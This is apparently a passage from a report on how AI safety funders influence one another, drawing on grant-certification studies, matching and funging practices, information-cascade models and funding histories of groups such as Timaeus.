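A European program endorsed some companies without giving them money. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) studied the SME Instrument, which gave small companies grants averaging €1.6 million. Between 2014 and 2017, the program received 14,904 applications from more than 40 countries and made 719 grants. Four experts scored each proposal independently, and the program funded the highest-ranked ones until each competition's budget ran out. Companies that scored at least 12 points out of 15 but went unfunded because the budget had run out received a certificate, the Seal of Excellence, meant to help them find other funders.

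Santoleri and colleagues compared companies just above and just below the cutoff for a grant and found that winning more than doubled the chance of later private equity investment. Most of this increase came from companies that filed patents after the competition, which suggests that investors were responding to what the grant had paid for. They also compared companies that narrowly earned a Seal with those that narrowly missed one, and found that the Seal made no difference to how the companies did.

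This is the most direct evidence against certification in these studies, but the Seal was a weak certificate. In an average competition, about 36% of applicants received a Seal and only 7% received a grant. Investors could also infer from a Seal that the program had preferred other companies, and the companies just over the 12-point line were the weakest Seal holders. A grant is scarcer and might have impressed investors more. But nearly all the companies just below the line for a grant held Seals, so whatever the winners gained over them did not come simply from experts having judged their proposals worth funding.

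#### Other programs

Grants don't always attract more money. Santoleri and colleagues review one study of a Chinese program that found no effect on venture funding, and another of a Michigan program that found companies raised more outside finance but didn't file more patents. Because patenting didn't increase, the extra finance in Michigan is harder to explain by the work the grants paid for, although patents capture only some of a company's progress.

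Howell's overview also describes a newer study of the US Air Force, which ran two kinds of SBIR competition at the same time after 2018. Companies that won an open competition, where they could propose any technology, became more likely to raise venture capital, while winners of conventional competitions on narrow topics did not. Both kinds of winner received money and an official award, so neither can be enough by itself to make a company more likely to raise venture capital. The open competitions attracted more startups without previous defense contracts, and they also had larger effects among companies that entered both kinds.

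In an older study, *Biomedical Academic Entrepreneurship Through the SBIR Program*, Toole and Czarnitzki (2005) found that biomedical companies that completed the second phase of the SBIR program were more likely to attract venture capital, and called this consistent with certification. But these companies had also finished the research, so investors could look at the results.

### Applicants who stop applying

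*The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, examined Dutch grants for researchers who had recently finished their doctorates. It used review scores to compare applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. Over the next eight years, those just above the line received more than twice as much research funding as those just below it, a difference of about €180,000.

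Part of this gap arose because the near-losers applied for later grants less often. Anyone looking only at who got money would have attributed the whole gap to later funders' judgment. Bol and colleagues also found no evidence that the winners succeeded later because of what they achieved with their first grant, so certification could have played a larger role here than Howell or Santoleri and colleagues found.

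The difference may come from who decides. A venture investor can ask to see a working prototype and loses money if it fails, while a panel of scientists has to judge a proposal for work no one has done yet. An earlier grant is one of the few things that distinguish two promising young researchers. But measures of achievement such as publications are also imprecise, and may miss some of what the first grant made possible.

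### How close these settings are to AI safety

AI safety has a handful of professional funders who know one another and mostly want the same thing. In the laboratory game, both players also benefit if the project is good, but the students were strangers who couldn't ask each other questions. The households that received TechnoServe's letters are a reasonable model for small donors who have heard of Coefficient Giving and little else, but a poor one for a grantmaker at Longview, who can call a colleague. Heutel's charities are the least similar, because they had many donors and served the public in well-understood ways.

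Venture investors look more like AI safety funders, since they are specialists who investigate before they pay. But they want profit, and the ones Howell interviewed had little regard for the government's choices. AI safety funders have more reason to respect each other's judgment, and they rarely have evidence as clear as a working prototype. In that respect they are closer to the Dutch panels, so certification could matter more to them than it did to the investors. An AI safety group that is refused a grant may also give up sooner than a company, which can support itself through sales, or a scientist, who may have a university salary.

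None of the studies described here covers AI safety grants. A comparable study of them would need a funder to share its scores and declined applications. Howell could use the Department of Energy's rankings only because she became an unpaid employee there. Researchers would also have to find out where the declined groups applied next, or they would repeat the problem in the invented example.

There may also be too few groups. A study would need about 240 near-winners and as many near-losers to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 19%. Even the Long-Term Future Fund, with its many small grants, would have taken years to produce that many close decisions, and much of its money went to individuals. A funder could instead delay announcing a random half of its first grants and see whether the announced groups raised money sooner. But in a field this small, other funders might well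 hear about the grants anyway.

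## How a first grant reaches other AI safety funders

AI safety funders learn of each other's decisions from published grant lists, advisers, matching offers and private conversations. A grant list gives a later funder the recipient's name and the amount, while a phone call can also reveal the reasons for the grant. Some donors give without learning of a decision, because they have guessed what a respected funder would do.

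### Published grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes a table of its past recommendations, listing the recipient, amount, donor and stated purpose of each. The purpose is nearly always "general support", so the table doesn't explain why a recipient was funded. Manifund's regrantors often explain their grants in public comments, which gives later funders more information.

Publication can also help a project by making funders aware of it. Gavin Leech co-wrote a survey of AI safety research in 2023 and asked for $8,000 to $17,000 to update it the next year. According to Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, two Manifund regrantors gave $9,000, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after Matt Putz came across the proposal in a public post by Manifund. Open Philanthropy chose not to fund the plan's polished report for policymakers, so it seems to have judged the proposal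 itself instead of copying the regrantors. Other donors gave another $12,000 through Manifund's site.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also publishes recommendations that it has no money for. In 2025 it listed for other donors what its recommenders would have supported with another $5 million or $15 million. Timaeus, for example, would have received a further $100,000 or $450,000. This list is more useful to other donors than a list of past grants because it shows which groups could still use money after SFF's own grants. A donor who follows it is relying on the same recommenders as Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main funder.

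### Recommendations to other donors

Coefficient Giving's advisers build quarterly or annual grant portfolios for individual donors, and offer this to anyone planning to give at least $250,000 a year to AI safety. On its application form for AI governance projects, Coefficient Giving asks whether it may share the applicant's materials with other funders, and it says more than 20 philanthropists are interested.

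A footnote to the 2024 version of that call contains some of the only public evidence on how often these donors follow the advice. According to Coefficient Giving, they did not act on most of its recommendations. Each gave far less than Coefficient Giving did, usually cared about only a narrow range of projects, and had other advisers. But together they would probably give more than $50 million to the field that year, and applicants who agreed to share their materials were substantially more likely to get funding.

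These figures don't measure the influence of first grants, because Coefficient Giving often recommends projects that Good Ventures isn't funding. Coefficient estimated in 2025 that its recommendations to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, though it was trying to recruit donors when it published that estimate. Even so, donors advised directly by its staff may hear good things about a group with no Good Ventures grant, which donors who read only the grant list wouldn't see.

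A rejected project can also reach another funder. Under Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals outside its AI safety program, staff may share promising applications they can't support with other funders unless the applicant objects. In AI governance, Coefficient, the largest funder, prefers to leave projects costing less than $200,000 a year to smaller funders, but it invites them to apply if those funders have declined.

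### Matching offers

SFF's funders sometimes promise to match what a group raises elsewhere, at a rate such as $2 for every $1, up to a limit. Applicants choose whether to take part. One aim, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, is to defer partly to other donors on how much a group should receive. The lead funder then partly follows other donors, since its final contribution depends on whether they give.

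Modeling Cooperation, a small grantee that builds software for studying competition between AI developers, had to raise $10,000 before it could receive any of a one-to-one match of up to $26,000. SFF's entire 2025 recommendation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a much older group, was a match of $1,607,000. Tallinn keeps any part of that sum that other donors don't match, so their gifts bring the institute money it wouldn't otherwise get.

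Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. According to the fund's *April 2023* (2023) grant report, the fund then wanted more independence, and Open Philanthropy agreed to match small donors two to one for six months, up to $3.5 million, as a transitional measure. A donor who saw only the match might have thought Open Philanthropy was becoming more enthusiastic about the fund, without realizing that the fund was becoming more independent of it.

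### Caps on one funder's share

A grantee's limit on how much of its funding comes from one source can work like a matching grant, even if no funder has offered one. Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. If a group is close to its limit, Good Ventures can't give more until another funder does.

Suppose a group can use $1 million and won't take more than 50% of its funding from Good Ventures, which would happily pay for whatever other donors don't cover. The group's total income then depends on the other donors as follows:

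| Other donors give | Good Ventures gives | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| $400,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

If other donors have given $300,000, another $100,000 from them brings in $100,000 from Good Ventures as well, and the group gains $200,000. If *c* is the largest share of its funding that the group will accept from Good Ventures, each outside dollar allows the group to accept another *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars from Good Ventures, which is $1 at a cap of 50% and about 67 cents at 40%. Once the group has its full $1 million, another $100,000 from outside donors saves Good Ventures $100,000 and the group gains nothing.

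There is also no match if Good Ventures never wanted to give as much as the cap allows. Its money would probably have gone to something else, so the field gains less than the group does.

All of this could happen without Good Ventures learning anything from the other donors. It may have thought highly of the group all along and been waiting for room under the cap. But its grant would appear after theirs in a grant list, so an outsider could easily conclude that the other donors had persuaded it.

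### Private checks between grantmakers

Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, warns new grantmakers that if they like a project more than their peers do, the peers may know something they don't, and suggests asking them. Asking is also the main way to learn that another funder declined a project, since funders rarely publish declines.

By August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and one team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes semi-regularly for about a year, though data protection rules and the sensitivity of the material made this hard for most applications. Manifund's staff had checked with the LTFF or another funder, Lightspeed Grants, on only two of about 20 grants, mostly because they didn't want to bother those funders.

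These checks are harder for some funders than for others. A funder that works in rounds can send colleagues one list of 40 names and ask for any serious concerns. A funder that takes applications all year has to interrupt colleagues for each one, and the applicant waits for the slowest reply. For a $10,000 grant, the delay may do more harm than the check prevents, and one suggestion was to check only grants above about $50,000.

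Grantmakers also disagree about what they should tell each other. Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, explains why the LTFF, where Linch evaluated grants, could not publish its reasons for declining projects. One commenter argued that funders shouldn't privately share expert opinions on a proposal, because the next funder should find its own expert. Linch disagreed, and favored privately sharing expert opinions from fields the other funder didn't know, concerns about an applicant's integrity, and judgments of unpublished work. But Linch would not tell another funder only that a proposal had fallen short of the LTFF's standard.

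The commenter seems right when the expert's opinion is a matter of taste, but less so when an applicant has presented a standard method as new. If the second funder is told that the method may be standard, it can check for itself. If it hears only that the LTFF wasn't impressed, it can either copy the LTFF's judgment or ignore it.

### Guesses about what a funder would do

Some donors funded projects without asking the LTFF about them first. An LTFF fund manager spoke to several who had done this because they were confident that the LTFF would fund the projects and they could pay faster. The manager checked and found that the LTFF had already declined some of the projects, and doubted that several others would have met its standard.

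These donors were relying on their own guesses about what the LTFF would fund, though they thought they were relying on its judgment. To predict its decisions well, they would have needed to know what its managers learned after reading an application, such as what a reference told them. A project can look like a typical LTFF grant to outsiders and still be rejected at that stage. Speed made the problem worse, because a donor hurrying to pay before the LTFF does is unlikely to ask whether the LTFF has already decided.

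Some funders have also caused trouble by making the opposite guess, that any unfunded project in the LTFF's area must have something wrong with it. Instead of guessing, donors in both cases could have asked applicants where else they had applied.

*Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* describes a more careful way for a Manifund regrantor to take other funders into account. The regrantor left some exciting projects alone because other funders could evaluate them more easily, and supported two projects that Open Philanthropy had, in a complicated way, passed on. Knowing what Open Philanthropy had done helped the regrantor find gaps, but the regrantor still had to decide whether to fill them.

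### When one grant makes another smaller

So far, an early grant has mostly made later funding more likely. But it can also lead a later funder to give less because another funder has already given, which AI safety grantmakers call *funging*. The last row of the table above is an example. Funging is the same free-riding that made economists doubt the value of announcing early gifts.

A dispute over Open Philanthropy shows why people object when a funder subtracts another funder's grant from its own offer. In late 2022 and early 2023, an AI safety project was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy when it received $200,000 through one of SFF's quick grants. Open Philanthropy then offered the amount in the project's lower budget, minus $200,000. A public complaint at first accused Open Philanthropy of cutting a grant it had already promised. The person who made the complaint withdrew that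 part after learning that the SFF grant came before Open Philanthropy's offer, which meant Open Philanthropy had not broken a promise.

The grantee still thought the result was unfair to SFF. It left Open Philanthropy with $200,000 more to spend on its own priorities, so SFF's money had in effect gone to Open Philanthropy instead of the project. Open Philanthropy hadn't talked to SFF first. The SFF money also wasn't tied to the program Open Philanthropy was considering, so the two grants could have paid for different things, and the grantee regretted not making that clear.

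Others saw less of a problem. A researcher whose Open Philanthropy grant had shrunk in the same way called this extremely reasonable, because both grants covered a fixed period of salary and the researcher didn't need the extra money. Some young organizations also do worse if they grow too fast, so a funder might want one to have $100,000 but not $200,000. An Open Philanthropy employee, who couldn't identify the case, agreed that once funders have committed to a grant, they generally shouldn't cut it by the full amount of someone else's.

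The main argument against cutting grants dollar for dollar in response to other funding is that it gives applicants a reason to hide that funding and smaller funders a reason to avoid anything Open Philanthropy might support. Suppose SFF thinks a group should have $400,000 and Open Philanthropy thinks it should have $600,000. If SFF pays its $400,000 first, Open Philanthropy adds only $200,000. If Open Philanthropy goes first, it pays all $600,000 and SFF pays nothing. Each funder therefore saves $400,000 by letting the other go first. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calls this kind of waiting "funder chicken" and says it makes fundraising slow.

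A grantmaker who had recommended grants for SFF described a compromise in which each funder pays half of what it thinks the group should have. If SFF thought the group should have $400,000 and Open Philanthropy thought $600,000, SFF would pay $200,000 and Open Philanthropy $300,000, whichever went first. The group would get $500,000, halfway between the two funders' preferred totals. The compromise requires both funders to state their figures honestly and talk to each other.

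Funging also makes certification harder to detect. For example, a funder might have a 40% chance of giving a group $500,000. If another funder first gives the group $200,000, that chance might rise to 60%, but the grant would shrink to $300,000. The expected grant would fall from $200,000 to $180,000, even though the first grant made the funder more likely to give. Someone who measured only the dollars that followed would wrongly conclude that the first grant had discouraged the funder.

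### Three funding histories

Public records show how some groups went from one funder to the next. The table below lists funding for Timaeus, Apollo Research (which studies scheming by AI models) and Epoch AI (which publishes data on trends in AI). Amounts marked "match" were available only if the group raised money elsewhere.

| | Timaeus | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Manifund $143,200; SFF $455,000 | SFF $643,000 | |
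| 2024 | Manifund, amount not given; SFF $343,000 | SFF $251,000 | SFF $600,000 |
| 2025 | SFF $70,000 and $206,000 match; Coefficient $2M and $1.5M | | |
| 2026 | SFF $829,000, including $316,000 match; Coefficient $160M to Resolution, the merged organization | SFF $315,000 | SFF $646,000 |

Only the Timaeus column starts with a known first grant. The entries for Apollo and Epoch come from SFF's table, which omits other funders' grants. Epoch started in 2022, two years before it appears there, so it presumably had other support first. Coefficient also lists Epoch as a grantee, but without the dates of those grants, it is impossible to tell which funder might have followed the other.

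It can also be unclear who is paying for an SFF grant. Dustin Moskovitz is providing $542,000 of Epoch's $646,000 from SFF in 2026, or 84%. His share is 97% for Apollo and 17% for Timaeus. SFF's recommenders may well have reached their own view of Epoch, but most of the money comes from a donor who was already supporting it through Coefficient.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total of $21.29 million for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million recommended by Lightspeed Grants. Its table doesn't show which grants Lightspeed recommended, so the grants to Timaeus and Apollo that year could have come from either group of evaluators.

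The best evidence that a small first grant influenced later ones comes from Timaeus. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, told Manifund that because the grant was public, other funders could easily see who was backing the work and why. He was "pretty sure" that this played a significant role in getting money from SFF and others. Richardson, writing for Manifund, thought the later funding would probably have come anyway, a notable concession because Manifund was raising money for its regranting program.

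Manifund's regrantors paid Timaeus in August 2023 and SFF's grant came that fall, so Timaeus had little time to produce results in between. If the Manifund grant influenced SFF's decision, it probably did so more through certification than through finished research. By 2025, when Coefficient gave $3.5 million, Timaeus had published several papers that Coefficient could judge directly. But the funders may not have decided in the order they paid. Timaeus may have applied to SFF before Manifund's regrantors paid.

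The funders could also have been responding to the same information. One of the regrantors, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland and knew his work. Two other respected researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, had endorsed the research plan. A later funder who trusted any of these people might have supported Timaeus without giving the Manifund grant much thought.

Manifund has used Timaeus's funding history to calculate a return, as if the donors had bought shares. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million for Resolution, or $32 million, and divides this by the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023, for a 53-fold return. The 20% is a guess, and the result would be the same if Coefficient had never heard of the Manifund grant. The calculation is a useful measure of how well the regrantors picked a group that others would later want to fund, but it doesn't show whether their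 grant influenced those funders.

Manifund also chose Timaeus because it had done so well. The calculation leaves out any groups that got a first grant from a regrantor and then found no other funder. Public records show who paid first, and they can rule out some explanations. For example, Coefficient's 2025 grants can't have influenced a funder's decision in 2023. Finding out why a later funder paid usually requires asking that funder, preferably while people still remember. SFF does this to some extent by asking donors to let it know if they make a significant gift after reading its list of further recommendations.

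## How following a lead funder produces shared mistakes

When a funder supports a group only because another funder did, it adds money but no new evidence about the group. Several funders doing this in turn create an *information cascade*, in which people reasonably copy earlier decisions and ignore their own evidence. A whole field can then make the same mistake without anyone in it reasoning badly.

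*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates this with two neighboring restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Each of 100 people then gets an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favor B, but the first person to choose has the one that favors A, so she goes to A. The second person can work out the first tip from that choice. It cancels out her own tip and leaves her with the original 51%, so she goes to A as well. She would have gone there whichever tip she had, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. The same is true of everyone after them, so all 100 people go to A.

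If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have known about two tips for B, counting his own, and everyone from then on would have chosen B. Copying the first person does her no harm, but it deprives everyone behind her of her information. Banerjee calls this a herd externality. Before they knew their places in line, all 100 people might have agreed to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices.

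### Equally good funders, one after another

The model in Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, is easier to apply to grants. Suppose half of all groups are good, and each funder's own evaluation is right 70% of the time. The funders decide in turn, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. A funder whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin. If the group is good, the first two funders can behave as follows:

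| First evaluation | Second evaluation | Chance | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | Favorable | 49% | Both fund |
| Favorable | Unfavorable | 21% | First funds, second flips a coin |
| Unfavorable | Favorable | 21% | First declines, second flips a coin |
| Unfavorable | Unfavorable | 9% | Both decline |

After the coin flips, both funders fund the group in 59.5% of cases, both decline it in 19.5%, and only one funds it in the other 21%.

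If the first two agree, the third copies them even when her own evaluation points the other way. The first decision is worth as much as her evaluation, and the second tips the balance. Everyone after her is in the same position and copies too. If the first two split, their decisions cancel out and the third funder starts afresh. The chance that the funders eventually settle on the wrong answer is therefore

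19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5) = 24.7%

If five funders evaluated the group independently, their majority vote would be wrong 16% of the time, and a vote of nine would be wrong 10% of the time. When funders decide in sequence, the error rate stays at about 25% however many join, because nearly all of them copy earlier funders. After four funders, there is a 96% chance that a cascade has begun.

The difference is larger for a group that needs just one funder. Five funders would all decline a good group about 0.2% of the time if they decided independently, but 19.5% of the time if they decided in sequence. Independent decisions would also give a bad group five chances to be funded by mistake. Each later funder still benefits from copying, because it would lower her error rate from 30% to 25%.

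Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are fragile, because even one that a million people have joined depends on the evidence of the first few. A single piece of public evidence can break it. In one of their calculations, evaluations are right 75% of the time, and 1,000 people end up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. Ten public signals along the way raise this to 98%.

That is only mildly reassuring for AI safety, which has about a dozen institutional funders and little public evidence about whether an organization is reducing risk. Most of that evidence comes from groups that have money. If funders support a weak group by mistake, they can at least judge the work it produces, but a good group that everyone declines may close before it has anything to show.

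In other ways the model is too pessimistic. AI safety funders talk to one another, and if they share their reasons as well as their decisions, enough contrary evidence will eventually change their minds. Funders also choose how much to give. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a result by Lee that people generally converge on the right action when they can choose from a continuous range, because small differences between their choices reveal what they know. But this helps less if, as seems likely, the size of a first grant mostly reflects the group's payroll.

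### When the first funder knows more

Some AI safety funders are better informed than others. Suppose a lead funder is right 80% of the time, five followers are each right 70% of the time, and half of all groups are again good. The lead funder makes a grant, but the first follower's own evaluation is unfavorable. The grant makes the odds that the group is good 4 to 1, and her evaluation multiplies them by 3/7, which leaves 12 to 7, or a 63% chance. Her best choice is therefore to copy the grant. By the same reasoning, she copies a decline even if her own evaluation is favorable.

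The second follower therefore learns nothing from her decision, and he copies too. All six funders are right 80% of the time, as often as the lead funder alone. If the five followers voted without the lead funder, the majority would be right 84% of the time.

Pooling all six judgments would do better still. With the best weights, the lead funder counts for about 1.6 followers, so the group should overrule it only when at least four of the five disagree. If the lead funder is right, the group is right as long as two followers are. If the lead funder is wrong, the group needs four:

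0.8 × P(at least 2 of 5 right) + 0.2 × P(at least 4 of 5 right) = 0.8 × 0.969 + 0.2 × 0.528 = 88%

Copying thus leads to 20 wrong decisions in every 100, compared with 12 if the funders pooled what they knew.

A slightly less accurate lead funder can be better for the field, as Bikhchandani and colleagues prove. If the first funder is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, the others all copy the first, so everyone is right 71% of the time. If the first funder is right only 69% of the time, the second relies on its own evaluation instead. The third can then combine two independent judgments with its own, and is right 78% of the time.

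The best order would therefore put the least informed funders first, though Bikhchandani and colleagues find it hard to see how that order would arise on its own. Parts of AI safety funding come close to it. Coefficient Giving prefers to leave the smallest AI governance projects to other funders, and Manifund's regrantors funded Timaeus well before Coefficient did. When small funders go first, the larger funder can at least see their judgments.

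The result also depends on the assumption that half of all groups are good. Suppose instead that only 20% are, and that funders support a group only if it is more likely good than not. A grant from the lead funder then raises the chance that a group is good to 50%, so the first follower funds it only if her own evaluation is favorable. But a decline lowers the chance to about 6%, and a favorable evaluation raises it to only 13%, so she declines whatever her own evidence. Where most applicants are weak, funders will probably copy declines more readily than grants, and good groups that the lead funder declines will get nothing from anyone.

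### Why copying can still be the better choice

In the main example, a follower is right 80% of the time if she copies and 70% if she doesn't. Asking her to decide alone therefore means asking for worse grants from her to benefit later donors. Copying also takes much less work than a proper evaluation, and AI safety has few people who can do one. JulianHazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, reports that Coefficient Giving regularly declined plausibly good proposals, or left them waiting too long, mostly because it lacked the staff to evaluate them.

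Copying the lead funder loses information, but the time it saves can be worth more. In the example, five more evaluations of a group that the lead funder has already judged raise the chance of a right decision from 80% to 88%, an average gain of 0.08 right decisions. If the followers instead spend that time on five groups that no one has evaluated, the chance of a right decision on each group rises from 50%, a coin flip, to 70%. Across the five groups, that is an average gain of one right decision, over twelve times as much.

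On these numbers, followers should usually trust the lead funder's judgment of groups it has examined and spend their own time evaluating others. A very large grant might still deserve a second evaluation, since a mistake would waste more money. This division of labor works only if donors know which grants came from a fresh evaluation, which a list of a group's supporters doesn't show.

### Deference in practice

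Most of the evidence on how often funders copy each other comes from insiders' stories. abrahamrowe (2025), in *On deference to funders*, describes a major grantmaker that relied mainly on another funder's opinions when it "evaluated" projects. The projects it supported achieved nothing, for reasons that were obvious to insiders beforehand. Abraham Rowe, who has worked in animal advocacy, doesn't name the grantmaker or say whether it funded AI safety. He published the piece as an unfinished draft and had very little confidence in it.

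Rowe's other stories are about organizations deferring to funders. One changed its strategy after receiving about three sentences of feedback, without discussing them with the funder or anyone else. Twice, leaders of organizations told Rowe that they had moved heavily toward a funder's position without fully understanding the argument for it, because the funder seemed to have thought about it a lot.

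Rowe accepts that there are good reasons to listen to funders, who compare many projects and aren't biased toward believing that any one of them will succeed. But funders hear too little bad news, because applicants hide their failures and don't like to criticize one another. As Rowe understands it, many employees of animal welfare organizations knew about persistent sexual harassment by certain people several years before the major funders did. A lead funder that is right more often overall can still know less than a follower about whether a founder is trustworthy. A follower who has heard about such behavior shouldn't disregard it because a funder that is usually better informed made a grant.

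Some apparent agreement with a funder comes from its power. In a comment on Rowe's post, Ozzie Gooen pointed out that an organization that depends on Open Philanthropy has good reason to do what the funder likes, whatever the organization's staff privately think. Another commenter worried that such organizations would come to believe in what they were paid to do, and that people who deferred to both them and Open Philanthropy would count the funder's opinion twice. For example, if ten groups take up a research topic because Coefficient favors it, a donor who sees eleven organizations supporting the topic, including Coefficient, may be seeing only one independent opinion.

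Advice to donors can have the same effect, and is harder to see. Coefficient's public database generally leaves out grants that its staff recommend to other donors. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that this is to avoid claiming credit for those donors' giving. As a result, an outsider who finds that Coefficient and another donor funded the same group can't tell whether the same staff recommended both grants.

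Followers' donations can also be treated as evidence of the lead funder's success. *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* (Hoffman, 2017) makes this argument about GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew and where Ben Hoffman once worked. GiveWell predicted how much good its recommended charities would do, but it measured its own impact by website visits and the money donors gave on its advice. From 2009 to 2011 it recommended VillageReach, a health charity working in Mozambique, and later came to doubt its analysis. According to Hoffman, it kept counting the more than $2 million that donors had given VillageReach as part of its impact.

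Hoffman argues that a funder can build up trust without anyone checking its results. Donors give because they trust the funder, the funder cites their gifts as a success, and more donors come to trust it. If the donors were only copying the funder, their gifts don't show whether it chose well.

He saw the same problem in EA Funds, which the Centre for Effective Altruism had just launched so that donors could let experts direct their giving. Employees of GiveWell or Open Philanthropy managed all four funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund. A donor who gave to that fund hoping for a second opinion on Open Philanthropy's choices would still have been relying on Open Philanthropy's staff. The Centre said when it announced the funds that it chose these managers because it respected the two organizations' evaluations the most, and because their staff knew best which gaps Open Philanthropy would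 leave.

In the discussion of Hoffman's essay, one commenter argued that donors had enough reason to follow GiveWell because its published reasoning showed that it decided better than they would. Someone who gets all her information from GiveWell and then makes the final choice herself has only an "illusion of control". Hoffman answered that GiveWell had made its work easy for others to check, but that this didn't mean it had checked the work well itself. Both seem right. A donor can follow a funder without proof that it is good if she has evidence that it decides better than she would. But if nobody checks the funder's work, she won't notice if it stops deciding better.

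Open Philanthropy has since built more of a track record. Berger wrote that its grantmakers make and track predictions about the grants they approve, and that its early grants are old enough to show results. Hazell cites the $250,000 it gave in 2019 to the students' side project that became MATS, which now trains around 100 researchers at a time. But the funder and a former employee chose which successes to mention, and Hazell says many of the most impressive ones are too sensitive to describe. Outsiders would learn more from the full set of predictions, including the wrong ones.

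### Similar people making the same mistakes

Funders can also make the same mistake without copying one another. If they have similar training, read the same things and know the same people, they may all misjudge the same kind of group. Keeping their decisions secret from each other would prevent copying, but it wouldn't prevent mistakes that come from these similarities.

Suppose five funders are each right 70% of the time, but all of them misjudge one kind of group, which makes up a fifth of the total. They judge the other four-fifths independently, and each is right 87.5% of the time. A majority vote is then wrong about 21% of the time, compared with 16% if their mistakes were unrelated. Adding more funders with the same background cannot bring the error rate below 20%.

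In 2025 the head of an AI policy advocacy group tried to measure how similar AI safety grantmakers are, using public profiles of staff at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures. The profiles showed one person with clear expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience. Counting each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one gave a total of about 5 advocacy experts. A similar count gave 19 people with research backgrounds, almost four for every advocacy expert. None of the staff seemed to have worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

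The weights are rough. Researchers outnumber advocates by about two to one if all the borderline cases count as advocates, and by about nine to one if they all count as researchers. The census also left out SFF's anonymous recommenders, and all five funders had declined to support the author's group.

The effect on grants is less clear. The author estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, thought advocates should outnumber researchers, and suspected that grantmakers favored people like themselves. But a funder that already believed research was more useful would hire researchers to evaluate it, so the preference could have come before the staff. Funders also ask outside political experts for advice, although the author thought some of them were too junior. The census makes it plausible that if one of these funders is wrong about advocacy, the others are too,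 but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, warned in 2016 that its approach could leave decisions to an insulated group of people who reinforced each other's views. More recently, it has brought in people with other experience. In 2026, it announced that it had hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

### Open Philanthropy's slow start on technical safety

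In October 2025, Coefficient Giving, the field's lead funder, admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and wrote that it was now "playing catch-up". It said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) had already been making some independent grants in that area.

The main cause seems to have been a shortage of staff. For a time, Open Philanthropy had only one person who focused mainly on funding technical research. Peter Favaloro, who worked on its technical grants, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held Open Philanthropy back too much and said it had struggled to hire more. He added that when it looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

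This episode shows that a lead funder can miss something important and that a separate funder can partly make up for it. It doesn't show that other funders copied the mistake, and AISTOF clearly didn't. But a donor could easily have taken Open Philanthropy's low spending as a judgment that technical research wasn't worth much, and so deferred to an opinion that Open Philanthropy didn't hold.

Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. These changes could improve its judgment by leaving more decisions to the people who know most about each grant. They could also make its judgment worse, and funders that copy it would become less accurate by the same amount. If the lead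 funder in the earlier example went from being right 80% of the time to 72%, the followers would still do best to copy it, and all six funders would be right 72% of the time. If they pooled their judgments instead, their accuracy would fall only from 88% to about 85%.

### Depending on one main buyer

An adviser to large donors argued in 2026 that two organizations the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as big. He compared Coefficient to the only buyer in a market with many sellers. AI safety has several other funders, but he thought the comparison held because, for many organizations, none of them could replace Coefficient as the main supporter. He acknowledged that he would benefit if donors spread their money more widely, since he runs an advisory firm and a small fund.

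His experience suggests that a lead funder can shape decisions before anyone applies for a grant. He had sat in strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. If organizations drop plans they expect Coefficient to dislike, even independent funders never see those plans and can't correct Coefficient's mistakes.

He also doubted that a large organization could get the same benefit by encouraging disagreement among its own staff. He argued that smart people are more likely to make up for each other's mistakes if they work in different organizations. Coefficient partly agrees, since it has asked for other funders who can correct its blind spots.

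A second large funder would help only if it made different mistakes. If Coefficient wrongly declined 20% of good groups, doubling its budget wouldn't help them. If a second funder were equally accurate and made its decisions independently, both would decline only 4% of good groups. But if the second funder declined half of the good groups that Coefficient had declined, both would decline 10%.

The adviser conceded that new funders might hire from the same pool of people, and some already do. Hazell spent two and a half years at Coefficient, his first full-time job in AI safety, then left to work on grantmaking strategy at the Astralis Foundation, one of the field's newer funders. Someone with that experience probably makes better grants than a newcomer, but is also more likely to share Coefficient's blind spots.

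## What a decline does and does not show

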